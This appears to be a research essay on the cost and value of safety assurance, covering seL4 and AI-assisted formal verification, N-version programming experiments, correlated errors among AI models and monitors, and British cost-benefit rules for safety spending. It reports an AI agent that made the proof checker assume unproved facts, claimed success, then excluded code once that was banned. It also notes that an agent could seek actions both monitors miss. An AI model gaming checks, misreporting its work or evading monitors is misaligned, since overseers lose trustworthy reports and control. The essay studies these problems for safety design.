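Aviation Week's *What Is The Certification Tipping Point?* reported that certification at Rockwell Collins had for the first time cost more than product development. The article attributed this to the difficulty of getting approval in several countries and the growing integration of cockpit systems. An overhead above 100% is consistent with Hilderman's 25 to 40%, because Hilderman was counting software engineering, while a company's certification budget may also include hardware, flight equipment and dealings with authorities.

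It is harder to say whether overruns are normal. The National Academies' *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) called the cost of highly dependable software "often exorbitant". In *Safe Software*, Wong, Demel and colleagues (2011) reviewed five safety standards, along with projects that overran badly and projects that produced safety-critical software at reasonable cost. They argued that mature processes and suitable tools can keep costs down. Their examples show that reasonable costs are possible, but because the projects were selected, a manager can't use them to estimate how likely such costs are.

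### A kernel with a mathematical proof

The best accounts of what very high assurance requires come from seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart, and a microkernel is a deliberately small one. An Australian team proved that seL4's C code does exactly what its specification requires, and a computer checked every step of the proof. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang et al., 2026) puts its proofs at roughly 200,000 lines.

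Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, counted 2.2 person-years for designing and writing the kernel and 20.5 for the proof. They estimated that the same work on a new kernel would take only 8 person-years in all, because the tools and experience now existed. The overhead again depends on the baseline:

| Baseline for an unproved kernel | Person-years | seL4 as built (22.7) | A repeat (8) |
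|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own development effort | 2.2 | 10.3 times | 3.6 times |
| A standard estimate from program size | 4 | 5.7 times | 2 times |
| Pistachio, an earlier microkernel | 6 | 3.8 times | 1.3 times |

The seL4 kernel and its first proof together cost $362 a line, and a repeat would cost $127. Klein and colleagues compared this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for EAL6, the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating product security. Even the highest level, EAL7, doesn't require a formal link between the design and the code, so seL4 appeared to offer more assurance for about a third of the EAL6 price.

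The comparison is weaker than it looks. The $1,000 seems to have come from Green Hills, which sells a competing kernel. *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) attributes a figure of that size to the company and describes it as the full cost from design to certification, whereas the seL4 figure does not include certification. In *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, Klein admitted that the comparison was "not entirely fair", since the Common Criteria mostly concern security properties and verification is only one part of an evaluation. Klein thought verification was the most expensive part, however.

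Most of the apparent fall in cost came from a lower cost per person-year. In that earlier paper Klein gave $700 a line for 25 person-years, which works out at about $240,000 per person-year. The $362 in the later paper implies about $140,000. At the older rate, seL4 would have cost about $640 a line. The 2016 article describes a cost of under $400 as excluding one-off investment in tools, but the 2014 calculation includes nine person-years of it. Without the tools, the later figure would be about $220.

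Comparing hours instead of money removes the effect of different wages. At 152 hours a month, the convention in COCOMO II, seL4 took 4.8 hours per line, and a repeat would take an estimated 1.7. The Brazilian fly-by-wire software took 1.6. If the estimate is right, a team that already has the tools could prove a small kernel correct with about the same effort per line as conventional level A development. The products differ, though, and the seL4 team did not have to produce the evidence that an aviation authority expects.

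### What AI has done to the cost of proof

The seL4 proofs were expensive mainly because experts wrote them by hand. AI agents can now do most of this work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Anthropic's Claude Code to verify xv6, a teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of code. They proved that the kernel preserves its internal rules whatever programs it runs, and that several user programs print only what they should. The project took 102 days, including building the proof framework.

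The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, or about 45 cents a line. That figure excludes rented computers and the time of the two researchers, who were heavily involved in the design and typed 6,058 prompts. If both had worked full time throughout, at the wages implied by the 2014 seL4 figures, the total would have been about $12 a line. On the same basis, the proof work in a repeat of seL4 would cost about $95 a line, roughly eight times as much.

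The xv6 proof includes hardware details and several processors running at once, which the original seL4 proof did not. But it doesn't show that one program cannot leak data to another, which the seL4 team proved separately. Despite these differences, a factor of eight is a large change, and the choice of baseline doesn't exaggerate it, because the seL4 figure is for a team that already has its tools and experience.

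Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, reported an even larger saving. Agents wrote and checked security software in SPARK, a programming language for high-integrity systems. Philipp spent about six hours supervising the agents on one encryption scheme, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable implementation. The ratio is 40, or about 20 after counting review and the time spent preparing the agents' instructions. Philipp called this single comparison "illustrative only". Most of the modules also had a much weaker guarantee than seL4, because the proofs showed that they would not crash from errors such as overflows, but not that they computed the right answer.

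Other results suggest that these projects were not flukes. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026), a general coding agent proved all 4,257 theorems in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs that run in parallel. Earlier AI systems had proved about 12 to 48% of the theorems they attempted, mostly in easier collections. On *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), a set of proof tasks for the Rust programming language, GPT-5 with a customised agent solved 56% at an average of 52 cents per task. In both cases people had already decided what to prove, which is a substantial part of the work in a new project.

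Deciding what to prove is also where the serious mistakes now happen. One of Philipp's agents swapped two fields when it derived encryption keys for a secure connection. Every proof succeeded because nobody had specified the order of the fields, and the mistake was found only when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with an independent implementation. Another agent could not complete some proofs, so it told the checker to assume the missing facts and reported success. When Philipp banned this, the agent began excluding code from the proof instead.

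Kaashoek and Zeldovich had a similar surprise near the end of their project, when they asked an agent whether all its work was finished. They learned that the theorem about surviving a power failure was empty because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full.

*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) treats human review as the new bottleneck and proposes that people review a 25-line specification while a machine checks the rest. *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (2026) offers some support, since formal specifications let a coding agent build parts of a compiler under supervision without human audits of the code. But specifications aren't always short. The xv6 theorem about what users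 see on the screen depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, plus an existing model of the processor. About 1,600 of those lines describe the result and the rest describe the machine, so a reviewer would have to read nearly as much as the kernel itself to trust the theorem. The reviewer could skip some of that reading for the next program on the same hardware.

Cheaper proofs help AI safeguards most where developers can specify the requirement exactly. A developer could write a specification for the software that controls which tools an agent may use, then prove that the software meets it. Cheaper proofs help much less with the model that classifies actions as harmful, because nobody has a comparable specification of a harmful action.

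### Fixed, size-dependent and recurring costs

A single multiplier also doesn't show how the cost changes as a program grows and is modified. Some costs are fixed, because a firm has to write safety plans and process descriptions, train its staff and show that its software tools are trustworthy however small the program is. In the seL4 project, the fixed cost was the nine person-years spent on tools and frameworks, 40% of the total. That fixed cost is the main reason a second kernel would take so much less work.

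Other costs grow with the program, because each new requirement needs its own review, tests and records. For conventional assurance, these costs grow slightly faster than program size, as in COCOMO II. Proof effort may grow much faster. According to *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff*, it grows roughly with the square of program size, so a program twice as long takes about four times as much work to prove. Well-separated components reduce the problem, and the same article describes parts of a file system that took 60% less effort per line than seL4. We can't tell from the xv6 project whether AI agents have changed this relationship, because xv6 is smaller than seL4.

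The remaining costs recur with each change. Duncan (2012) observed in *At the Sharp End* that the work of developing, verifying and documenting safety-critical software "is largely repeated for each version". Even if a new version alters only a few lines, the team has to find out what else those lines affect and repeat the tests that depended on them.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a firm spends $500,000 on plans, tools and training and $50 per line of code on assurance, then repeats 40% of the per-line work for each later version.

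| | 10,000 lines | 100,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| First version | $1 million ($100 a line) | $5.5 million ($55 a line) |
| Each later version | $0.2 million | $2 million |
| Total after five later versions | $2 million | $15.5 million |
| Share spent on later versions | 50% | 65% |

The smaller program costs almost twice as much per line at first. Solcept warns of the same effect and says its multipliers are too low for products with only a simple safety function, because the paperwork and hardware-fault protection are large compared with the function itself. These fixed costs limit the saving from isolating critical code. A firm that shrinks its critical code from 100,000 lines to 10,000 still pays the full fixed cost, though it saves most of the per-line cost.

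In the seL4 records, recurring effort varied widely with the type of change. Klein and colleagues found that small local optimisations took about a day to write and two or three days to verify. A new system call that combined existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a week or so to prove. Adding interrupts and a new way of managing memory took several person-months to build but 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify. The change that took the most effort for its size was a faster way for programs to reply to each other. It changed less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the kernel and took about a person-year to verify, 17% of the original proof effort. In return for this work, the team no longer had to fix implementation bugs in the verified code.

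With AI agents, routine changes take much less work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated xv6 26 times during the project, and each update affected proofs throughout the kernel because it moved the machine code in memory. For the 25 updates they could measure, the median repair took 35 minutes of agent time and two human prompts. The longest took 12.2 hours and included a change to what the code was supposed to do. All 25 repairs used 1.8% of the project's agent time. Most of these changes were mechanical, so they are closer to seL4's small optimisations than to its redesigns.

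Recurring cost probably matters more for AI than for aircraft because developers replace their models so often. If a safeguard has to be assured again for every model, its developer pays the recurring cost several times a year. If the safeguard sits outside the model and its guarantee doesn't depend on how the model behaves, much of the original evidence should remain valid when the model changes.

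## Experiments on what redundancy and stricter assurance buy

A firm that pays several times the ordinary price for safety software expects fewer dangerous failures. It can write several versions of a program and use the majority output, or test and review one version more thoroughly. Researchers have studied majority voting in controlled experiments since the 1970s. There is much less evidence on integrity levels, which drive most of the spending.

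### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification. The versions run side by side, and the system acts on the majority answer. Development costs roughly N times as much. The promised benefit, like that of redundant hardware, depends on the versions failing independently.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in the mid-1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked alone from the same specification, which Knight and Leveson had revised after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing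 would not remove the same mistakes from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared each version's 241 outputs per input with those of a trusted program. Because each input represented an unusual radar event, they estimated that the million inputs corresponded to about 20 years of use.

The versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, which was 100 standard deviations above the prediction, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

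Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of all the faults involved more than one program. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, so teaching at one of them can't have been the cause.

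### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several former students objected. They called the programming process casual and the 200 acceptance tests too few, and they thought a program with a six-page specification was too small to allow much diversity. They argued that a rigorous method would have removed most of the faults and that UCLA's own experiments had revealed very few identical faults.

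In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they could find no sign that the UCLA experiments had tested whether versions fail independently. Counting identical faults does not test this, because different faults can make two versions fail on the same input. Their students' programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though Knight and Leveson conceded that UCLA may have chosen difficult inputs. UCLA's later specification was 64 pages long because it prescribed algorithms, which left programmers less room to differ. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics had since tested 20 versions of another program and also rejected independence.

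The reply is convincing on independence, but the critics had a point about discipline, since later experiments with stricter methods produced fewer shared faults. The choice of program may also have made the result look worse. Bishop noted in *Review of Software Design Diversity* that the missile program combines many conditions with a logical OR, so a wrong value for one condition stays hidden unless all the others are false. Two versions with unrelated faults therefore tend to fail on the same inputs. Bishop thought the program might be close to a worst case for this effect.

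### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how teams that never communicate can still fail together. Let θ be the share of all possible programmers whose version would fail on a particular input. If we pick two programmers at random, both versions fail on that input with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives:

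chance that both fail = (average θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the prediction for independent failures. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so when some inputs are harder than others, the versions fail together more often than predicted.

Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that 10% of programmers get each of these wrong, and that nobody fails on the rest. A single version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. Two versions both fail on 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in a million if their failures were independent. Three versions with a majority vote fail on about 2.8 in 10,000, which is only 3.6 times better than one version. Voting can even make failure more likely, because if 60% of programmers get an input wrong, a majority of three will get it wrong 65% of the time.

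The model assumes that all the teams come from one population. Bishop reports that Littlewood and Miller later showed that teams using different methods may find different inputs hard, so their versions could fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Bishop saw this happen with two versions of a nuclear shutdown program. When one version got a certain output wrong, it always gave 1, and when the other got it wrong, it always gave 0, so they could never both be wrong at the same time.

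### What voting still gains

Voting can still reduce failures when versions fail together more often than chance would predict. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a single version failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000, and three versions with a vote failed on about 0.4 in 10,000, roughly an 18-fold improvement. Given the versions' individual failure rates, the improvement would have been about 640-fold if they had failed independently.

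The beta factor, the share of failures with a common cause, lets us compare these gains with those for valves and sensors. The gain is roughly 1/beta, so a gain of 18 corresponds to a beta of about 6%.

| Experiment | Faults left per 1,000 lines | Gain from three versions over one | Equivalent beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, 27 versions | 3 | 18 times | 6% |
| NASA, 20 versions | 1 | 4 times | 25% |
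| University of Iowa and Rockwell, 12 versions | 0.5 | 13 times | 8% |

The fault densities and the two later gains come from Bishop's review. The NASA figure is uncertain because the failure rates in Knight and Leveson's reply imply a gain of about 30-fold. On these figures, separately written programs were about as independent as similar pieces of equipment on the Norwegian oil and gas installations, where beta was 11 to 20%.

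The benefit also varies a lot around the averages. In the NASA experiment, 60 to 80% of the possible sets of three versions masked every failure, depending on the operating mode, while about a tenth reduced failures by 20% or less. A firm that pays for three versions gets only one set, and can't easily tell beforehand how much it will reduce failures.

### What copies cost in hardware

Redundancy can require much less extra hardware when engineers know exactly what form a fault will take. In computer memory, the usual random fault is a bit that flips from 0 to 1 or back. To correct one wrong bit, the memory needs enough check bits to show which bit is wrong, or that none is. With 64 data bits and 7 check bits, there are 72 possibilities, and 7 bits can represent 128. Six check bits would not be enough, because they can represent only 64. An eighth check bit lets the memory also detect two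 wrong bits, which brings the total to 8 check bits for every 64 data bits, or 12.5%.

Processors can fail in too many ways for such a short code to cover, so engineers usually repeat the work and compare the results. The overheads below count only bits and copies. Real designs have somewhat higher overheads because of comparison and synchronisation.

| Method | Overhead over unprotected hardware | What it catches | What it misses |
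|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | 12.5% more storage | Corrects one wrong bit per 64-bit word and detects two | Some larger errors, and wrong data that a program stored |
| Two processors that compare results | About 100% more processor area and energy, little extra time | Faults that make the results differ | Design faults in both |
| One processor that runs the program twice | About 100% more time and energy, no second processor | Temporary faults that affect one run | Program bugs and many permanent faults |

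The NASA Office of Logic Design warned that the memory code works for wrong bits that are stable, but that signals which oscillate or settle between 0 and 1 need separate analysis.

If stopping is safe, a system can shut down when its two processors disagree, without identifying which one is wrong. The Airbus A310 ran two different programs for its slats and flaps on separate processors and disconnected the system if they disagreed, because the aircraft could still land safely without it. Swedish railway signals turned red when their two programs disagreed. Bishop calculated that if half of all versions contain a fault, a pair that stops on any disagreement has at most a 25% chance of being unsafe, compared with up to 50% for three versions that vote. Where stopping is safe, two versions can therefore protect better than three for two-thirds of the price, though they stop more often. Many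 AI agents could also pause on a disagreement.

### Do higher levels produce fewer defects?

The safety engineer John McDermid has asked what evidence there is that following software safety standards makes software safer. In the ideal experiment, many teams would write the same program at different assurance levels. Comparing the defect density of existing avionics code at levels A and B is a poor substitute, because level A software tends to do harder jobs. Stricter verification also finds more of the defects that exist, so better code can have a higher recorded defect density.

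The voting experiments offer some indirect evidence. In the Iowa and Rockwell project, the same 12 programs went through two rounds of acceptance testing. After the first round, they had about 0.5 faults per 1,000 lines, and 7 of them were free of known faults. After the second, they had about 0.05 faults per 1,000 lines, and 11 were free of known faults. A version that had passed both rounds therefore had about a 92% chance of being fault-free. Bishop's cautious estimate is that three versions that had passed only the first round had a 68% chance of masking every fault, and a more generous estimate is a little over 90%. Testing one version more seems to have helped at least as much as adding two more versions.

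That is evidence for thorough testing, but not for the particular activities that each level requires. In *Explicate '78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) tried to find the reasoning behind those activities. Working at NASA for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, they rewrote DO-178C as an explicit argument that software meeting the guidance is acceptably safe. They began with level D and then added what each higher level contributes. For instance, level C adds detailed requirements and the software's architecture, and level B adds verification by someone other than the work's author.

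Holloway and Graydon observed that the warrants, the reasons why the evidence supports each conclusion, are "difficult to discern". A level A team has to test how each condition in the program affects its decisions, but the guidance makes it hard to find why this should give the right amount of confidence for software that could cause a crash. They also observed that the argument relies on the system's requirements and on a separate safety process. If the requirements are wrong, a team could meet every objective and still produce dangerous software.

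Airliners are extremely safe all the same, and DO-178 and its successors have guided their software development since 1982. This counts in favour of the guidance but doesn't show how much it contributed. There is no comparable fleet with software developed without it, and engines, pilot training and air traffic control improved over the same period. Pilots and backup systems also prevent many software failures from becoming accidents. If software would cause 2% of accidents without the guidance, and the guidance prevents half of those, total accidents would fall by only 1%, which would be impossible to distinguish from the effect of the other improvements.

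Experiments can't measure what redundancy and stricter assurance contribute at the reliability that aviation requires. The FAA's limit for catastrophic failures is about one per billion flight hours, and Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no test could confirm that redundant software versions fail independently at such rates. The aviation record therefore supports software assurance, backup systems and trained crews in combination. An AI developer that copied only the integrity levels would have no good estimate of how much of that safety it was getting.

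### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

AI has made it cheap to write extra versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to coding agents built on 23 models, each working in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common shared mistake, which appeared across vendors and languages, was to draw the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

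Sets of three versions with a vote failed on 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for a single version. Ron and colleagues considered this strong evidence that voting is useful, but one bad version accounts for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for a single version drops to about 173. A better acceptance test that caught it would have achieved more than four-fifths of the improvement without tripling the computing needed to run the software. Voting did little against mistakes that the versions shared, and the worst sets of three still failed on 419 inputs.

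Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems and 12 mostly small or older models. Voting among five versions raised the share of fully correct programs from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. The figure fell to 24% when all five versions came from one model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. The versions' failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict.

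Models also tend to give the same wrong answers to questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, but they measured whether programs failed the same tests, not whether they gave the same wrong answer, so the two findings may both be right. It is therefore unsafe to assume that better models will share either fewer or more blind spots.

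Shared failures limit how much a larger panel can help. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, so no method of choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8%. An estimate of this shared failure rate based on how often pairs of models failed together was only 2.3%. Relying on pairwise overlap can therefore make a large panel look safer than it is.

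Real voting schemes often fall well short of the ceiling. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

### What a second AI checker adds

An AI monitor judges someone else's work, so studies of AI judges are the closest evidence on what a second checker would add. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

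effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding similar judges could never raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6, the same kind of limit that beta places on redundant valves. On two of the three main datasets the best single judge beat the panel, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, and on the third they were nearly tied. Kohli included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable minority opinions.

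*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 in a panel of ten judges, which made the panel equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

A company checking an agent's actions would probably not use a majority vote. It could block an action if either of two monitors objected, so what matters is how often both miss the same harmful action. If each misses a share m, and their misses have correlation φ, both miss:

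m² + φ × m × (1 − m)

The table applies the correlations from the judge studies to two monitors that each miss 1 harmful action in 100.

| Correlation between misses | Harmful actions that both miss, per 10,000 | Gain over one monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 | 100 times |
| 0.21 | 22 | 4.6 times |
| 0.39 | 40 | 2.5 times |

Adding a second AI monitor would double the cost of monitoring and might therefore reduce misses by a factor of about 2.5 to 4.6. If false alarms are as correlated as misses, two monitors that each block 2% of harmless actions would together block about 3.2 to 3.5%. These estimates are rough because the judges were classifying and grading text, with error rates around 30% in Kohli's main test, and a monitor's rare misses may overlap more or less than the judges' errors did. The second monitor could be much less useful against an agent that deliberately looked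 for actions both monitors would miss.

Using a different kind of AI model as a second judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper, faster type of judging model and found that the two made mostly the same errors, so passing doubtful cases from one to the other gained little. Nuclear engineers protect a reactor by different physical means, such as shutdown rods and a concrete containment building. The equivalent for an agent might be an AI monitor plus a fixed limit on payment size, which would still hold when the monitor is wrong about what a payment is for.

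## How regulators weighed safety costs against lives saved

A plant owner who has reached SIL 2 could nearly always spend more and reach SIL 3, so regulators need a rule for how much spending is enough. Under British safety law, regulators compare the cost of a measure with a money value for the deaths it would prevent. Aviation regulators limit how often a failure may occur and set stricter limits for failures with worse consequences. Legislators have sometimes ignored the calculations, usually after a fatal crash.

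### What preventing a death is worth

The value of preventing a fatality measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk. Timms (2006), in *Determination of Safety Integrity Levels Taking into Account ALARP*, quotes an explanation from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. If an average person would pay £10 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, then 100,000 people would together pay £1 million to prevent one expected death. The £1 million is therefore not the price of a particular person's life or the compensation a court would award for a death.

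The figure depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. *Evaluating train protection systems* (Riddington, Beck and Cowie, 2004) cites an early review of questionnaire studies that found values from £50,000 to £8.25 million in 1987 pounds. Governments still choose one figure so they can compare projects. Britain's official value was £1.59 million in 2009, and the US rail regulator used $6 million at about the same time.

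Britain once placed a higher value on preventing a death on the railways than on preventing one on the roads. Later surveys found that people valued the two about equally, even after a serious train collision, according to *The economics of railway safety* (Evans, 2013). The surveys also found no reason to place a higher value on preventing a death in a large accident. This matters for train protection, which mainly prevents large accidents.

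### Gross disproportion

In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a safety measure is worth taking if it costs no more than its benefits are worth. ALARP, the British rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", is stricter. The owner must take the measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment about the death of a coal miner.

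No formula defines when a safety measure's cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. As a rule of thumb, HSE has used a multiple called the disproportion factor, under which costs may reach three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice the benefits for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public. An owner can't use a cost-benefit calculation to avoid established good practice or to justify an intolerable risk, which for a worker means a chance of death above about 1 in 1,000 a year.

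Even a high disproportion factor may justify little spending if an accident is rare. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant that will run for 25 years, with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Eliminating the risk would prevent casualties worth £9,283 on average over those 25 years. With a disproportion factor of 10, the owner might have to spend about £93,000 to eliminate it.

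Evans thinks the factor is a historical accident. In 1949 there was no official value for preventing a death, and the miner's widow received £984, or about £27,000 in 2009 prices. A court with such sums in mind could reasonably require employers to spend much more than the compensation. The modern value of preventing a death is about 60 times that £27,000, but the law still seems to require the factor. Britain's rail regulator replies that Parliament would have worded the law differently if it had wanted a different test.

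The factor could also serve as a safety margin, since estimates of rare accidents are often wrong by a factor of three or more. But HSE already expects owners to use cautious inputs or show that their conclusion would hold despite such errors, so an owner who then applies a factor of ten allows for much of the uncertainty twice.

### When is SIL 3 worth paying for?

Timms gives an equation for the most an owner should have to spend on making a safety function more dependable:

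maximum extra spending = G × V × F × (P1 − P2) × L × N

G is the disproportion factor and V is the value of preventing a death. F is the number of demands on the function each year, P1 and P2 are the function's chances of failing on demand before and after the upgrade, L is the plant's remaining life in years, and N is the number of deaths if the function fails.

Suppose a SIL 2 function fails on 1 demand in 200, a SIL 3 version would fail on 1 in 2,000, and the upgrade costs £600,000 over 30 years. The table compares two invented plants, using a value of £2.2 million per death and a disproportion factor of 5, as recommended in *ALARP Framework* (2019) by The 61508 Association, a British industry group.

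| | Toxic gas plant | Remote storage tank |
|---|---|---|
| Demands on the function | 1 in 10 years | 1 in 100 years |
| Average deaths if it fails | 10 | 0.1 |
| Expected deaths prevented over 30 years | 0.135 | 0.000135 |
| Value of those deaths | £297,000 | £297 |
| Maximum extra spending | £1,485,000 | £1,485 |
| £600,000 upgrade to SIL 3 | Required | Not required |

The gas plant has to upgrade only because of the disproportion factor. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the upgrade, which costs £600,000, twice what it is worth. The storage tank would fail the test with any factor HSE has used.

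The result also depends on whether the new function really reaches SIL 3. Abrahamsen and Røed (2010) examined a function that shuts off an undersea oil well. Its calculated chance of failure was 2.2 in 10,000, well within SIL 3. But the calculation assumed experienced subcontractors, and in their example the subcontractor was new to the Norwegian continental shelf. They recommended rating such uncertainties in a workshop before accepting the level, and concluded that this function might not merit a SIL 3 rating.

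Their method has no cost test, but its result can be used in one. If doubts about the gas plant's contractors put the upgraded function's estimated failure rate at 1 in 250 demands, the upgrade prevents only 0.03 deaths. The owner should then have to spend at most £330,000, so the £600,000 upgrade no longer passes the test. The money might be better spent on training the contractors than on more equipment.

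An example from the 61508 Association shows how quickly the benefits of further risk reduction shrink. In it, a plant could add an independent safety function against a hazard that threatens 13 workers. At SIL 2, the function would be worth £6,840 a year, including damage avoided and the disproportion factor. Making it ten times more dependable, which requires SIL 3, would raise this to £6,849, so the owner could justify spending only £9 more a year for the higher level.

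The first tenfold reduction in risk removes 90% of the expected harm, the next removes 9%, and the one after that 0.9%. Likewise, if an AI's harmful actions all do equal damage, a monitor that catches nine in ten of them provides 90% of the possible benefit. A company could justify paying several times as much for the remaining 10% only if the potential loss were large or the AI took a very large number of actions. The company would also need an agreed value for the harm, which regulators have for deaths but not for most of what an AI agent could do wrong.

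### Britain chose the cheaper train protection system

Train drivers occasionally pass red signals by mistake. Automatic train protection (ATP) prevents most of the resulting accidents by continuously monitoring a train's speed and braking when the driver goes too fast for the signals or the track. After a collision at Clapham Junction in London, a public inquiry recommended in 1989 that British Rail install ATP on much of its network within five years.

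British Rail's trials showed that automatic train protection (ATP) worked but was expensive. It would have cost £750 million and saved about 50 lives, or roughly £14 million per life, according to the trade magazine StrategicRISK. The official analysis, as summarised by Evans, discounted future costs and benefits and estimated the cost at £482 million and the safety benefits at £57 million.

The transport minister rejected network-wide ATP in March 1995. Accidents that ATP would have prevented caused only about 3% of railway deaths and injuries, excluding trespassers and suicides (Hansard, the official report of Parliament, 30 March 1995). The government's safety advisers thought that other investments would save more lives for the money. The opposition wanted a narrower scheme, and one of its members argued for fitting ATP to the busiest 30% of the network, which carried 80% of passenger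 miles (Hansard, 3 July 1995).

The railways instead developed the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS). It brakes a train that passes a protected red signal or approaches one too fast, but it doesn't supervise trains continuously. Railtrack, the company that owned the tracks, estimated that TPWS would prevent about 65% of accidents caused by trains passing red signals, for about 20% of the cost of ATP. On those figures, preventing the remaining 35% would cost more than seven times as much per accident.

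Train companies had little commercial reason to buy even the cheaper system, as the rail regulator, ORR, acknowledged in *Revising railway safety regulations* (2014). The government therefore made train protection compulsory in August 1999. Installation was complete by 2003.

Estimates of the cost rose repeatedly. HSE's early estimate was £100 million, according to Railway Gazette. The assessment published with the regulations put it at £130 to £155 million, including £40 million for cab equipment and £10 million for driver training. Fifteen months later, Hansard for 30 November 2000 recorded an industry estimate of about £330 million. Evans later used £550 million over 20 years, which may include running costs that the earlier figures left out. Railtrack and the train-leasing companies faced the first bills, but Evans thought taxpayers probably bore most of the cost through railway subsidies.

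Evans estimated the safety benefits of TPWS at £99 million, using a value of £1.25 million per death prevented. The government had used a higher value, equivalent to about £3.46 million in the same period's prices, according to Hansard for 24 July 2002. Scaling up Evans's casualty figure to match the government's value brings the benefits to roughly £200 million. At that level, TPWS would have passed an ordinary cost-benefit test on the cost forecast in 1999 but failed it on the later figure of £550 million.

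TPWS has nevertheless worked well. Evans reported that, as of early 2012, Britain had had no fatal accidents of the kind ATP prevents since TPWS was installed. The 1999 regulations treated TPWS as an interim measure, but some routes will use it until the 2040s.

### Was rejecting ATP a mistake?

The 1995 decision looked bad after two crashes on the line west of London, which killed seven people at Southall in 1997 and 31 at Ladbroke Grove in 1999. However, the train that passed the red signal at Southall already had ATP, and nobody had switched it on. Brightmine's *The future for UK train protection systems* concludes that the ATP would have prevented the crash if it had been in use. The bigger problem was the rule that allowed trains to run with the equipment off, which spending more on equipment would not have fixed.

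Riddington and colleagues, working for a public inquiry into train protection, criticised the original analysis for leaving out catastrophes. British Rail had recognised that an accident could kill ten times as many people as the seven killed in the worst recent one, but it found no accepted way to include this. Riddington and colleagues simulated 25 years of accidents on one busy route 1,000 times, varying both the number of accidents and the deaths in each. In more than half of the simulations, automatic train protection (ATP) was worth more than it cost.

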